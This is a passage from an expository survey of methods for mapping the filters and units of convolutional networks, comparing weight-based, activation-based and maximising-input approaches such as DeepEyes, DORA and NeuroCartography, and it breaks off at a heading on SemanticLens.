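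cos(a, b) × cos(p, q)

Two filters can have the same blueprint but apply it to unrelated mixtures of 512 channels. The similarity between their channel strengths is then close to zero, so the map doesn't show the filters as related. Comparing blueprints and channel strengths separately would probably be more informative than comparing all 4,608 weights at once.

Another option is to plot every slice as its own point, as two of the studies below do for ordinary layers. The plot shows which small patterns a layer uses, but it isn't a filter map, because each unit is spread over hundreds of points.

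### Edges that form a circle

In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) looked for the overall shape of such a collection of slices. They trained 100 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and took all 6,400 first-layer slices, each with nine weights. They subtracted the mean from each slice, normalised it, and kept the 1,920 slices (30%) with the closest neighbours.

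They then used Mapper, a method that draws a network of small clusters. It projects the points onto two principal components, divides the projection into overlapping bins, clusters the points within each bin, and joins clusters that share points. The network formed a ring of edge filters whose orientation turned steadily, much like the ring made from V and H. Persistent homology, which detects holes that remain over a wide range of distances, also found one clear loop in the data. It doesn't need a flat picture, so the circle is unlikely to be a product of the drawing.

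The circle didn't appear in every layer. In the second layer of the same networks it was very weak, even among the densest 10% of 204,800 slices. Networks trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had five clusters in the first layer instead of a circle, but a clear circle in the second. In VGG-16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, the circle was the dominant structure in layers 2 to 12. Layer 13 had a different structure, and layer 1 had only 192 slices, too few to determine its structure.

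These results describe only the densest slices. For most layers of VGG-16, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson kept the densest 30% of slices, and the other 70% may not lie near the circle. This probably explains why Babaiee and colleagues saw no recognisable structure in 2024 when they looked at random slices from VGG and other ordinary networks. A t-SNE map of all the slices might look just as shapeless, even if some of them form a circle.

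Some evidence suggests that the circle is useful to a network. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson fixed a first layer to an ideal circle of edges, trained the rest of the network on MNIST, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. It got 28% right, compared with 12% for fixed random filters and 11% for normal training. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network was still poor at the task, but the gain is large for a change to one layer. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) later built layers with fixed weights from the same circle.

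### How varied the slices of ordinary layers are

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) examined variety in a much larger dataset of 1,464,797,156 3×3 slices from 21,436 layers of 647 trained networks. The networks covered 11 tasks and 71 training sets, although 355 of the networks were ImageNet classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each slice by its largest absolute weight, ran PCA on the nine resulting numbers, and compared groups of slices by their distributions along each component.

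They also used entropy to measure how evenly a layer's variance was spread over the nine possible directions. The average was 0.69 (with base-10 logarithms), which converts to about five effective directions in the same way that entropy converts to perplexity. It fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, or from between five and six effective directions to about three. Deep layers therefore tend to use a narrower range of small patterns.

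In the extreme case, large networks trained on CIFAR-10 had deep layers where nearly every slice was a scaled version of one pattern. A map using cosine distance would show those slices as a single clump, or two if some copies were negative. With straight-line distance, they would spread out along a line according to their scale.

On average, 12% of the slices in a layer did almost nothing because all nine of their weights were near zero. In 9.9% of layers, more than half the slices were like this. Dividing each slice by its largest weight makes these slices look as strong as the others, so it is worth colouring a weight map by the original size of the weights.

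Retraining a small network from different random starting weights barely changed the overall distribution of slices, and networks for different tasks and types of image mostly had similar slices. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the differences they found to layers with many near-zero or repetitive slices. Two slice maps with the same overall shape are therefore weak evidence that the two networks have learned the same things.

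### Recurring shapes in depthwise filters

Depthwise filters have a much clearer structure. For *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million trained filters of size 5×5 and as many of size 7×7. They left out filters from first layers, subtracted the mean from each remaining filter and scaled it to length 1. A plot of 7×7 filters from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on three principal components already showed separate clusters.

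To name the clusters, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each filter into one number between 0 and 1 and then reconstructed it. They reconstructed filters from 500 evenly spaced numbers and identified ten patterns by eye. The ten were positive and negative versions of a central spot, a cross, a horizontal edge-like pattern, a vertical edge-like pattern, and a second-derivative pattern. Absolute cosine distance would merge each positive and negative pair, leaving five patterns. The autoencoder didn't work well for 3×3 filters, but k-means, a standard clustering method, found similar spots and edges in them.

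A 7×7 filter counted as belonging to a cluster if its cosine distance from some reconstruction was below 0.3. This was true of 97% of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny and 95% in ConvNeXt Tiny, compared with 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in ConvMixer, two networks with different designs. The threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but random filters with 49 weights would rarely come that close to a given pattern. A bigger limitation is that the reconstructed patterns form a continuous line with borders drawn by hand, so the test shows that the filters occupy a small part of the available space, but not that there are gaps between the ten groups.

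Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have more filters that fit the patterns, but their figures support this only loosely. Among ConvNeXtV2 networks trained on the standard ImageNet set, the Huge version is more accurate than Tiny (86.3% against 83.0%), but only 82% of its filters fit. The training data seem to have a clearer effect, since ConvMixer filters had no visible patterns after training on CIFAR-10 or on just ten ImageNet classes.

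### Replacing thousands of filters with eight

Filters that look similar might still function differently. In 2025 the same group, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, tested this in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* by moving filters between networks. They trained a ConvNeXt network on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of the new network on the natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with filters trained on the natural objects. Shuffling the filters across layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2%.

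Filters from a network trained on food photographs did 9.5 percentage points better at recognising cat and dog breeds than filters from a network trained on those breeds. The food dataset was about twenty times larger, and filters from larger datasets generally did better. The pointwise layers learned from scratch how to use the frozen filters, so these experiments show that the filters work well as a general-purpose set, but not that two similar filters had the same role in their original networks.

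*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* reports a more direct test. Babaiee and colleagues replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network, without retraining, with its closest match of the form ax + b, where x is one of a few standard filters and a and b are numbers fitted to the original. The best x is always the one with the highest absolute correlation, |r|, with the original, so this is effectively a test of 1 − |r| as a distance between filters.

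They chose the standard filters by starting with 50 reconstructions from an autoencoder and repeatedly removing the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. After a second round of search around the best candidates, they were left with eight. The ImageNet accuracies were as follows:

| Network | Depthwise filters | Original accuracy | Eight selected filters | Ten evenly spaced filters | Eight random filters |
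|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 1.0% |

The selection used the accuracy of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, so HorNet is the fairer test, and it lost only 6.3 points. This is good evidence that depthwise filters with a high absolute correlation are nearly interchangeable once each gets back its own scale, sign and offset. The remaining loss comes from differences between filters in the same group. Most of these differences seem unnecessary. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny from scratch with the eight patterns frozen and only the offsets b trainable in the depthwise filters, and it reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for normal training.

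The eight patterns include close matches to a blur, a spot with a darker surround, and horizontal and vertical edge detectors. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates them to the idealised filters of scale-space theory, a mathematical framework for analysing images at different levels of detail.

A weight map of a depthwise layer should therefore show a few large families of filters that perform the same kind of operation but don't necessarily respond to the same subject. Two identical edge filters will respond to different things if one is applied to a channel that is active for fur and the other to a channel that is active for wheels. The map would put them at the same point, but removing one as a duplicate could lose information that the other doesn't carry.

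## What do maps built from activations over a dataset show?

A map built from activations places units close together when they respond similarly to the same images. It can therefore separate two edge filters that have identical weights but take input from different channels. But it shows only how the units respond to the images in the dataset, so a different dataset can give the same units different neighbours.

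### From an activation map to a few numbers

For a fully connected unit, the descriptor is simply its list of responses, one per image. For a convolutional unit, whoever makes the filter map has to decide how much of each activation map to keep. Suppose three units produce these 2×2 activation maps for one photograph of a cat:

| Unit | Top row | Bottom row | Average | Maximum | Value at top left |
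|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear detector | 8, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Fur detector | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Paw detector | 0, 0 | 0, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Averaging gives all three units the same value. It discards where a unit responds and whether the response is concentrated or spread out. The average also combines the strength of the response with the size of the object, so a fur detector gets a higher average from a cat that fills the photograph than from a small one in the distance.

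The maximum separates the fur detector from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish ears from paws. It also ignores how often a pattern occurs, and a single stray response can determine the value. Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, used this descriptor for a VGG16 network that sorts patches of mammograms into normal and possibly malignant. They recorded each unit's maximum for every test image and plotted the units of the last convolutional layer with PCA. When a radiologist outlines a region of a mammogram, the system enlarges the points of units whose activation maps overlap with it, which restores some information about position. Lu and Perer had not yet evaluated the system extensively, so their work illustrates the method but doesn't show that neighbouring units detect the same thing.

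A third option is to sample patches, recording every unit's response at a few positions in each image. A patch with an ear in it activates the ear detector but not the paw detector, so the two get different descriptors. But small shifts then count as differences. The left-column and right-column filters described earlier have nearly identical averages and maxima, but their values at any one position may differ. Sampling also discards information about which patches came from the same image.

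Some evidence suggests that sampling preserves the overall structure. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes a method that takes the values of all units at one random position per image. The resulting graphs branched in much the same way as graphs built from the complete activations. However, those graphs represented inputs, so this is only indirect evidence for maps of units.

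In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) keep the positions and average over images instead. They divide the images into groups, such as the ten digits, and average a unit's activation maps within each group, position by position. They then subtract the average over all groups and join the results into one list. With a 28×28 activation map and ten groups, the list has 7,840 numbers, however many images there are. This suits digits that are all centred, but in ordinary photographs an object can be anywhere, so the averages are probably blurred. Averaging also removes differences within a group. If one unit responds only to 7s with a crossbar and another only to 7s without one, their averages for the group can be equal even though they never respond to the same image.

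Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, shortened lists of activations for another purpose, training simple classifiers on them. An early layer of ResNet50 produces 802,816 values per image, so they reduced each activation map to at most 8×8, either by taking regularly spaced values or by averaging neighbouring ones. The same reduction would leave at most 64 numbers per unit and image for a filter map. Averaging weakens a small response, but taking regularly spaced values can miss it.

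### Units that specialise during training

Rauber and colleagues avoided the question of position by mapping only fully connected layers. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and recorded each unit's responses to 2,000 test images. They measured distance as 1 − |r| and laid out the maps with MDS. Their unit maps show the 512-unit last hidden layer of a small convolutional network.

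For MNIST, the points in Rauber and colleagues' maps formed only vague clusters. They coloured each point by how much its unit helped to tell 8s from other digits, which they scored using a method that builds many partly random decision trees. The most helpful units were scattered over the map before training but close together afterwards. The other nine digits showed the same change.

The change with training is more informative than the grouping itself. Two units that respond mainly to 8s have correlated responses, so using 1 − |r| as the distance necessarily places them near each other, and the colours partly repeat information already in the positions. But the untrained layer had no such groups when given the same images, so training must have produced sets of units that respond mainly to the same class.

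Training changed the maps of images much less. In a fully connected network that Rauber and colleagues also trained on MNIST, 84% of an image's six nearest neighbours on the t-SNE map belonged to its own class before training, and 98% did afterwards. A layer with random weights can apparently keep similar images together without groups of specialised units.

For SVHN, Rauber and colleagues gave each unit the colour of the class for which it scored highest, and a stronger colour for a higher score. The map consisted largely of compact single-colour patches, which they describe as an almost complete division into groups with related roles. They scaled the scores separately for each class, so the best unit for recognising 4s gets a strong colour even if no unit recognises 4s well.

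Unit 460 had the colour for the digit 3. On the map of images, Rauber and colleagues found that it responded selectively to 3s on a light background, which formed a separate cluster from 3s on a dark one. It also responded strongly to a 5 that looked rather like a 3, also on a light background. Units with the same colour may therefore respond to quite different pictures of the same digit.

Rauber and colleagues judged the groups of units by eye. In a doctoral thesis, *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, Minch (2023) repeated the procedure with the same datasets and network designs. Minch also reports compact groups after training, with the clearest maps for MNIST. This makes it less likely that the groups were peculiar to one set of trained networks. It doesn't show that the units in a group could replace each other. Testing that would require ablation, which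 Meyes and colleagues combined with maps of units.

### The DeepEyes filter map

Pezzotti and colleagues wanted a filter map that works for convolutional layers and can be updated while the network trains. DeepEyes samples patches from every batch of training images, by default enough to cover at least half of each image. It compares two filters by their weighted Jaccard similarity:

similarity = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

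where a and b are the two filters' responses to the same patch, and both sums run over all sampled patches. The formula assumes that responses are never negative, which is true after a ReLU.

Suppose one filter's responses to three patches are (4, 0, 8) and another's are (2, 0, 4). The smaller responses to each patch add up to 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 and the larger ones to 4 + 0 + 8 = 12, so the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5. The correlation is 1, because the second filter always responds half as strongly as the first.

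Sensitivity to strength is a weakness if the aim is to find redundant filters. A copy of a filter at a tenth of the strength has a similarity of only 0.1 to the original, although the next layer could often compensate by increasing its weights. The descriptor restricted Rauber's work to fully connected layers, but correlation could be calculated just as easily over sampled patches.

DeepEyes then passes the similarities to t-SNE. Pezzotti and colleagues don't explain whether they first convert the similarities into distances or use them directly as t-SNE's probabilities. The two methods can give different maps.

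The colour of a point shows which class the filter responds to most. DeepEyes adds up the filter's responses to patches from each class and picks the class with the highest total. A class with many more images than the others could therefore be picked because it contributes more patches. The size of the point shows how strongly the filter favours that class.

Pezzotti and colleagues call two of the quantities in DeepEyes "perplexity", and neither is the t-SNE setting. All three use the formula 2^H, but with different probabilities:

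- For a sampled patch, DeepEyes divides each filter's response by the total response of the layer. If four filters respond with 6, 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the perplexity is 1.75. A histogram shows these values for all sampled patches, and a layer whose histogram has stopped changing is ready for closer inspection.
- For a filter, DeepEyes divides the total response to each class by the total over all classes. A low perplexity means that the filter responds mainly to one class, and gives it a larger point.

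DeepEyes calculates both of these from the responses, whereas the user chooses the t-SNE setting.

Waiting for a layer to become stable matters because filters change during training. If the sums in the similarity formula still include responses from early training steps, they partly describe the filters as they were then. Pezzotti and colleagues mention a similar problem with another display in DeepEyes, where a filter that has died can still look active because of a strong response early in training.

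### Smaller networks with the same accuracy

Pezzotti and colleagues used DeepEyes to simplify two networks:

| Network | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | First layer cut from 20 to 10 filters, first fully connected layer from 500 to 100 units | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Detector of dividing cells (mitosis) in tumour tissue | First fully connected layer, with 100 units, removed | 95.9% | 95.9% |

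The filter map showed some evidence of these changes, but in the first layer of the MNIST network, the clearest signs came from a heatmap of each filter's maximum response and how often it responded. After 100 training steps, ten of the 20 filters had very low maximum responses, and several others responded to every patch.

The filter map contributed more to the decision about the 500-unit layer. It showed groups of units coloured by digit, and Pezzotti and colleagues concluded from duplicate and dead units that the layer was too large. The map had no group for the digit 5. They selected a unit associated with 5s and checked it on the Input Map, which plots image patches instead of filters. The unit also responded strongly to 3s, so they kept the final layer to separate the two digits.

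The accuracy of the smaller MNIST network shows that 10 filters and 100 units are enough for this task. It doesn't show that the filters in a clump were interchangeable, because the smaller network learned its own filters. The map also doesn't provide a rule for choosing 100 units over 50 or 200. Pezzotti and colleagues don't compare their design with a network shrunk by the same amount without a map, and MNIST is easy enough that many small networks might do equally well.

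For the mitosis detector, both the filter map and the Input Map of the 100-unit layer separated the two classes. The Input Map gives a stronger reason to remove the layer. It positions patches by the activations that the layer receives, so a clear separation suggests that the last convolutional layer already largely separates the classes. The filter map shows the units of the 100-unit layer itself, and specialised units there could equally mean that the layer is useful.

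Veta and colleagues, who had built the detector, told Pezzotti's group that they had arrived at the same design after several blind modifications. This gives the decision some independent support, though only for a single network. Pezzotti and colleagues warn that projection errors may affect both the Input Map and the filter map, and they leave interactive checks of the layouts to future work.

### Comparing layouts for the same units

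Krug and colleagues compared a wider range of layout methods. They wanted pictures like those of brain activity in neuroscience, with one coloured picture for each class and every unit in the same position across pictures. They also wanted units with similar responses to be close together, so that each picture shows a few large regions of high or low activity.

They tested 11 methods on MNIST, using a fully connected layer of 128 units and a convolutional layer of 128 filters. Six were basic methods:

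- PCA, t-SNE and UMAP
- a graph that links the 7.5% most similar pairs of units, and then pulls linked units together
- a self-organising map, which assigns units to the cells of a grid
- a particle method that moves similar units together while keeping the points evenly spread

Each of the other five methods took the layout from one of the five basic methods and spread the points evenly, without using any more information about similarity.

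On the fully connected layer, every method produced regions of similar activity, although the self-organising map split some sets of similar units into several regions. Krug and colleagues fill the space between points by blending the colours of nearby units. Because the t-SNE map had gaps, the blending made one active region look much larger than it was and wrongly suggested that most units were highly active for the digit 0. A scatterplot without colour between the points would not have this problem.

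Krug and colleagues then did 100 runs of each method that spreads the points. They measured how much the coloured pictures changed after blurring or shrinking, and counted the separate coloured regions. For the fully connected layer, UMAP and t-SNE, each followed by spreading, did best. t-SNE had slightly but not significantly lower errors after blurring and shrinking, while UMAP gave clearly better regions. For the convolutional layer, UMAP with spreading was best on every measure, and t-SNE with spreading often did worse than PCA or the self-organising map with spreading.

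These results are a good reason to use UMAP with spreading for pictures of this kind, but they don't show that UMAP preserves neighbours better. Smooth pictures with a few large regions score well on these measures, even if the nearest units on the map aren't the nearest by the original distance. A layout could shuffle the units within a region and score almost as well. Krug and colleagues also don't report a perplexity for t-SNE. If they kept scikit-learn's default of 30, each unit's neighbourhood was about a quarter of the layer, and a lower value might have changed the ranking.

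Spreading also removes the tight clumps that Pezzotti and colleagues treat as a sign of redundancy. In slides on the method, Krug (2023) says that units closer together in the layout are more similar across the groups of images. After spreading, this can only be roughly true, because spreading moves near-duplicates apart and brings unrelated units on either side of a gap closer together.

The fixed positions are useful for following a network through training. Krug and colleagues saved a small network trained on MNIST after each of 1,875 batches and used the layout calculated from the final version for all the earlier ones. The colours changed most in the first 100 batches and very little after about 500. Since no point moves, every change in the pictures comes from the activations. But the positions reflect only the similarities at the end of training, so the pictures can't show when two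 units became similar. Separate maps from before and after training can.

### How the choice of images changes the neighbours

Blank patches can change the correlation between two units. Suppose two units respond to two patches with (4, 8) and (8, 4). Their correlation is −1. Adding two background patches that activate neither unit makes the responses (4, 8, 0, 0) and (8, 4, 0, 0), and the correlation rises to 0.64. The DeepEyes similarity is 0.5 in both cases, because a patch with two zeros adds nothing to either sum. Correlation therefore depends on how much background the images contain, which may be useful information or simply a result of how someone cropped them.

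A narrow set of images has a larger effect. Krug, Olson and Stober (2023), in *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*, mapped layers of the ImageNet network VGG16 using only photographs of faces. They grouped the faces by the dataset's race, gender and age labels. A large part of each group's map was white, which means that the units there responded about as strongly as their average over all groups.

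Some of these units may have been inactive, and others may have responded equally to all faces. Krug and colleagues point out that the units may also detect things that don't appear in pictures of faces. A wheel detector and a dog fur detector could therefore be neighbours on this map but far apart on a map made with photographs of cars and dogs. In their earlier work on clothing images, the researchers interpreted a similar white region as a sign that the network was too large or that some of its units never responded. Ruling out the possibility that the images lack what the units detect would require testing a broader set of images.

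The study of faces also included random groups as a comparison. These produced weaker colours and smaller differences than the groups based on labels, so chance alone doesn't explain the patterns. The same comparison would be useful for any map built from group averages, because averages over random groups differ mainly by chance.

Krug and Stober later applied the same kind of map to VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, with 126 groups that combined race, age and gender. The smallest group had 22 images, and they limited the larger ones to 640. If responses vary equally within each group, an average over 22 images has about five times the random error of an average over 640, so the smallest groups can add a good deal of noise to the descriptors.

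The number of values in a descriptor also matters. If the descriptors of 128 units were lists of ten unrelated random numbers, a unit's best match among the other 127 would typically have a correlation of about 0.75. With 2,000 numbers per unit, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.06. Averages over ten classes are much less noisy than random numbers, but ten is still few values to compare, and two units can have similar averages for all ten classes while detecting different things.

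Using class averages also makes the units' positions depend on the labels, so groups of units associated with the same class are less surprising on such a map than on Rauber's map or the DeepEyes map. Even when labels affect only the colours, they can change what a unit seems to do. In another case study, Pezzotti and colleagues examined AlexNet, an object-recognition network, while it learned to recognise styles such as "Romantic" and "Vintage". One unit clearly responded to faces, but faces appeared in pictures of many styles, so its responses did little to separate the new classes.

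## What do maps built from each unit's strongest inputs show?

Most filters in a late layer respond strongly to only a few images, so a descriptor built from a whole dataset consists largely of weak responses. Some researchers compare units using only the inputs that activate them most strongly. People already use these inputs to work out what a unit detects, and there are few enough to inspect individually. On the resulting map, two units are neighbours if similar images activate them most strongly, even if their responses to other images differ.

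Maps built from each unit's strongest inputs leave out images that excite the unit moderately or suppress it. The strongest inputs can also be unrepresentative. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked at the output unit for "Siberian husky" in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The unit responded most strongly to a picture from the class "dogsled", probably because such pictures contain several dogs. Anyone who saw only that picture might conclude that the unit detects sledges.

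### How DORA measures distance

DORA is a method for comparing the units of a single layer. It starts by collecting natural or synthetic inputs that maximise each unit's activation.

To collect natural images that strongly excite a unit, the user divides a dataset into equal blocks and takes the image from each block that excites the unit most. With 50,000 images in blocks of 500, this gives 100 images per unit. Larger blocks give images that excite the unit more strongly. The user also rescales each unit's responses to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, so that units with large outputs don't dominate.

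Synthetic inputs require no dataset. The program starts from random noise, calculates which small changes to the image would increase the unit's response, makes them, and repeats this for several hundred steps. Bykov and colleagues build the image from frequencies instead of separate pixels, and shift, rotate or rescale it between steps, which makes the result easier to recognise. Different random starts can produce different pictures, so they make several for each unit.

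DORA then runs all these inputs through the network. Write μ(j|i) for the average response of unit j to the maximising inputs of unit i. Two units A and B give two short vectors:

r(A) = (μ(A|A), μ(B|A)) and r(B) = (μ(A|B), μ(B|B))

The Extreme-Activation distance depends on the angle between them:

distance = √((1 − cos(r(A), r(B))) / 2)

Suppose A's inputs produce average responses of 10 in A and 5 in B, and B's inputs produce 4 in A and 8 in B. The vectors (10, 5) and (4, 8) have a cosine of 0.8, so the distance is 0.32. If neither unit responded to the other's inputs, the vectors would be at right angles and the distance would be 0.71. The distance can reach 1 only if each unit's inputs strongly suppress the other unit.

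This is the pair-wise version. The layer-wise version uses longer vectors, which contain the average response of every unit in the layer. If a third unit responds with 0 to A's inputs and 8 to B's, the vectors become (10, 5, 0) and (4, 8, 8), and the distance between A and B rises to 0.45. Two units are close by this measure if their maximising inputs have a similar effect on the whole layer.

The synthetic version uses raw responses because rescaling them would require a dataset. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a unit's responses therefore changes its distances. Multiplying the responses by a constant does too. If B's responses were ten times as large, the pair-wise vectors would be (10, 50) and (4, 80), and the distance would fall from 0.32 to 0.07, even though each unit would still respond most strongly to the same inputs. In their experiments the angles were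 usually similar for natural and synthetic inputs, so this may not matter often, but it is worth checking in a layer where some units have much larger outputs than others.

Bykov and colleagues draw the map by giving UMAP a table of the distances between all pairs of units. They chose UMAP because it is fast, has few settings, and had done well in other people's comparisons. t-SNE could use the same table. On their map of the 1,000 units in ResNet18's output layer, classes from the same broad category formed visible clusters.

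DORA helpfully lets researchers trace a surprising distance back to a few pictures. The output units for "zebra" and "lionfish" are close because each responds to the other's maximising inputs, and both animals have black and white stripes. The units for "broom" and "safe" are close only because of watermarks, which are all that four of the pictures that excite both units have in common.

### The "Star Wars" unit

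Natural maximising inputs can only show what the dataset contains. Bykov and colleagues illustrate this with unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, using a very large collection of images that it hasn't released. The unit's synthetic inputs show *Star Wars* imagery. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet images that excite the unit most are only the nearest substitutes and don't reveal what it detects.

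A map built from those substitutes would still place unit 744 among neighbours, with no sign that its position was doubtful. Synthetic inputs avoid the gap in the data, but a person still has to recognise what they depict, and Bykov and colleagues say that natural images are generally easier to understand.

### Do the distances match human categories?

Bykov and colleagues tested their distances on output units, because each of these units has a known class. If a distance reflects what units detect, the units for two breeds of dog should be closer together than those for a dog and an aircraft carrier.

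They used four human-made measures of how far apart two classes are. Three come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The fourth, Word2Vec, compares the class labels using word vectors learned from text. Bykov and colleagues calculated the correlation between each table of semantic distances and each table of distances between units, then averaged over the four measures. The first three rows below use responses to the whole dataset:

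| Distance between units | Eight ImageNet models | Eight CIFAR-100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson (ordinary correlation) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman (rank correlation) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Natural inputs, pair-wise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Natural inputs, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic inputs, pair-wise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Synthetic inputs, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

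The layer-wise natural version beat Pearson distance on all 16 models. Bykov and colleagues chose its settings using the same semantic measures, but on only one of the 16, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result. They describe the synthetic version as on a par with the methods that use data, but even its layer-wise form scored below Pearson distance on average on both sets of models.

For natural inputs, the match with human categories was best with blocks of only 50 images. The top image in a block of 50 produces a strong response but not an extreme one, so the very top images overall are probably not the best guide to what a unit detects.

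These correlations call for caution because WordNet groups words by meaning rather than appearance, so a distance that correctly places "zebra" near "lionfish" because both have stripes will score lower. More importantly, each output unit was trained to detect a named class, while a hidden filter has no such label and may detect a texture or a fragment of text that has no place in WordNet. The test therefore doesn't establish that the Extreme-Activation distance is better than correlation for hidden filters, which are what most filter maps show.

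### Finding units that don't belong

Bykov and colleagues also used the distances to look for unusual units. As a test, they trained ResNet18 on 200 classes of small photographs and the ten MNIST digits, then tried to pick out the ten digit units among the 210 outputs. They ran five standard outlier detection methods on the table of distances and scored each method by the chance that it rates a random digit unit as more unusual than a random photograph unit. Guessing would score 0.5.

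Averaged over the five methods, the pair-wise distance scored 0.90 with natural inputs and 0.89 with synthetic ones, compared with 0.80 for Pearson distance. But the choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of distance. With the local outlier factor, which looks for points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, Pearson distance scored 0.53 and the synthetic pair-wise distance scored 1.00. With a one-class support vector machine, Pearson distance scored 1.00 and the layer-wise natural distance scored 0.67. The test was also easy, because white digits on a black background look very different from photographs.

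The detectors worked from the original distances and never used the UMAP picture, where an isolated unit may not look isolated.

The same approach was useful in hidden layers. Bykov and colleagues applied it to networks that other people had trained, using synthetic inputs, and flagged roughly the most unusual 1% of units in a late layer. In ResNet18, where that layer has 512 units, the synthetic inputs for flagged unit 154 looked like Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for writing, but some of its photographs have watermarks.

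The researchers checked this by adding random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary images. Unit 154 distinguished these copies from the originals with a score of 0.94 on the same scale. Its nearest neighbours by the original distance were also sensitive to the characters. This check is better evidence than the outlier score, because the layer-wise synthetic distance used for ResNet18 was one of the weaker options in both earlier tests.

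Other networks gave similar results. In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 flagged units had inputs resembling Chinese characters. In DenseNet121, one of the ten flagged units detected Chinese characters, and widening the search to 35 units revealed one that detected Latin text. That unit still detected Latin text after retraining on chest X-rays, with its score falling only from 0.84 to 0.81. Hospitals put text on X-rays, so a unit like this could mislead a medical network.

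An unusual unit isn't necessarily harmful, though. In the CLIP network, the most unusual unit responded to white backgrounds, and the other five flagged units seemed to detect things that were merely rare. The method can also miss a common fault. If a hundred units in a layer had learned to detect watermarks, none of them would be an outlier. A map is more useful in that case because it can show the whole group. On the MobileNetV2 map, the units most sensitive to Chinese characters formed a distinct cluster that included three of the flagged units.

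### Grouping units by the images they share

Park, Das and colleagues used a simpler comparison in *NeuroCartography* (2021). They took the 200 ImageNet pictures that excite each unit of InceptionV1 most. To compare two units, they divided the number of pictures in both sets by the number in at least one of them. Two units that share 100 of their 200 pictures have a similarity of 100/300, or about 0.33. Once a picture is in a unit's set, the strength of the unit's response to it doesn't affect the similarity.

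Comparing every pair of units would be slow, so NeuroCartography uses random hashing, which sorts units into buckets in such a way that similar ones probably land together. For a similarity s, the chance that two units share at least one bucket is

1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

For units that share 50 of their 200 pictures this is over 99%, and for units that share only 20 it is about 25%. The first grouping can therefore put loosely related units together, such as a car detector and a road detector, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs.

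A second step separates such pairs by comparing activation maps. It marks the positions where each unit is active and measures how much the marked areas overlap. A car and the road beneath it occupy different parts of the picture, so their detectors should end up in different groups. However, two units stay together if their areas overlap enough in just one of up to 100 sampled images, so a group can contain units that usually respond in different places.

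The map in NeuroCartography doesn't use these groups. It comes from a separate calculation that gives every unit a vector v and adjusts the vectors to reduce this cost for each sampled pair of units i and j that share a top picture:

−log σ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − Σₘ [log(1 − σ(vᵢ·vₘ)) + log(1 − σ(vⱼ·vₘ))]

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m runs over ten randomly chosen units. The first term pulls the pair together, and the rest pushes both away from the random units. UMAP then places the vectors for units from all the layers on one plane.

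As a result, two units that are close on this map tend to respond to the same photographs, even if they detect different things. A dog-face detector, for example, belongs near a dog-tail detector. Park and colleagues describe a dog-face unit that is grouped with other dog-face units but is away from them on the map, beside detectors of furry bodies and furry heads. The groups are therefore better than the map for finding redundant filters, because neighbours on the map may detect different parts of the same animal.

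Members of the same team later extended the vectors to compare different networks, and the same network at different stages of training. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, ConceptEvo, which also gives every image a vector and gives each unit from a new network the average vector of its top images. To test this, the team showed 260 people sets of six units, five from one group and one random, with each unit represented by nine image patches. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, people's choices agreed with the groups at 0.90 within one network and 0.86 across networks and training stages.

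This is good evidence that the groups make sense to people, although a random intruder is fairly easy to spot. The groups came from the full vectors, so the test provides little evidence about the UMAP picture.

Another of ConceptEvo's measurements does depend on the two-dimensional layout. It uses how widely a network's units spread over the layout to track how varied they are, because the same calculation sometimes gave infinite values with the full vectors. In a VGG16 network trained with too high a learning rate, the figure dropped from 1.48 to −1.80 in one pass through the training data. Training had clearly gone wrong, since almost all the units in the last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to backgrounds, but the size of the drop partly reflects how UMAP arranges points.

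### SemanticLens and the use of a second model

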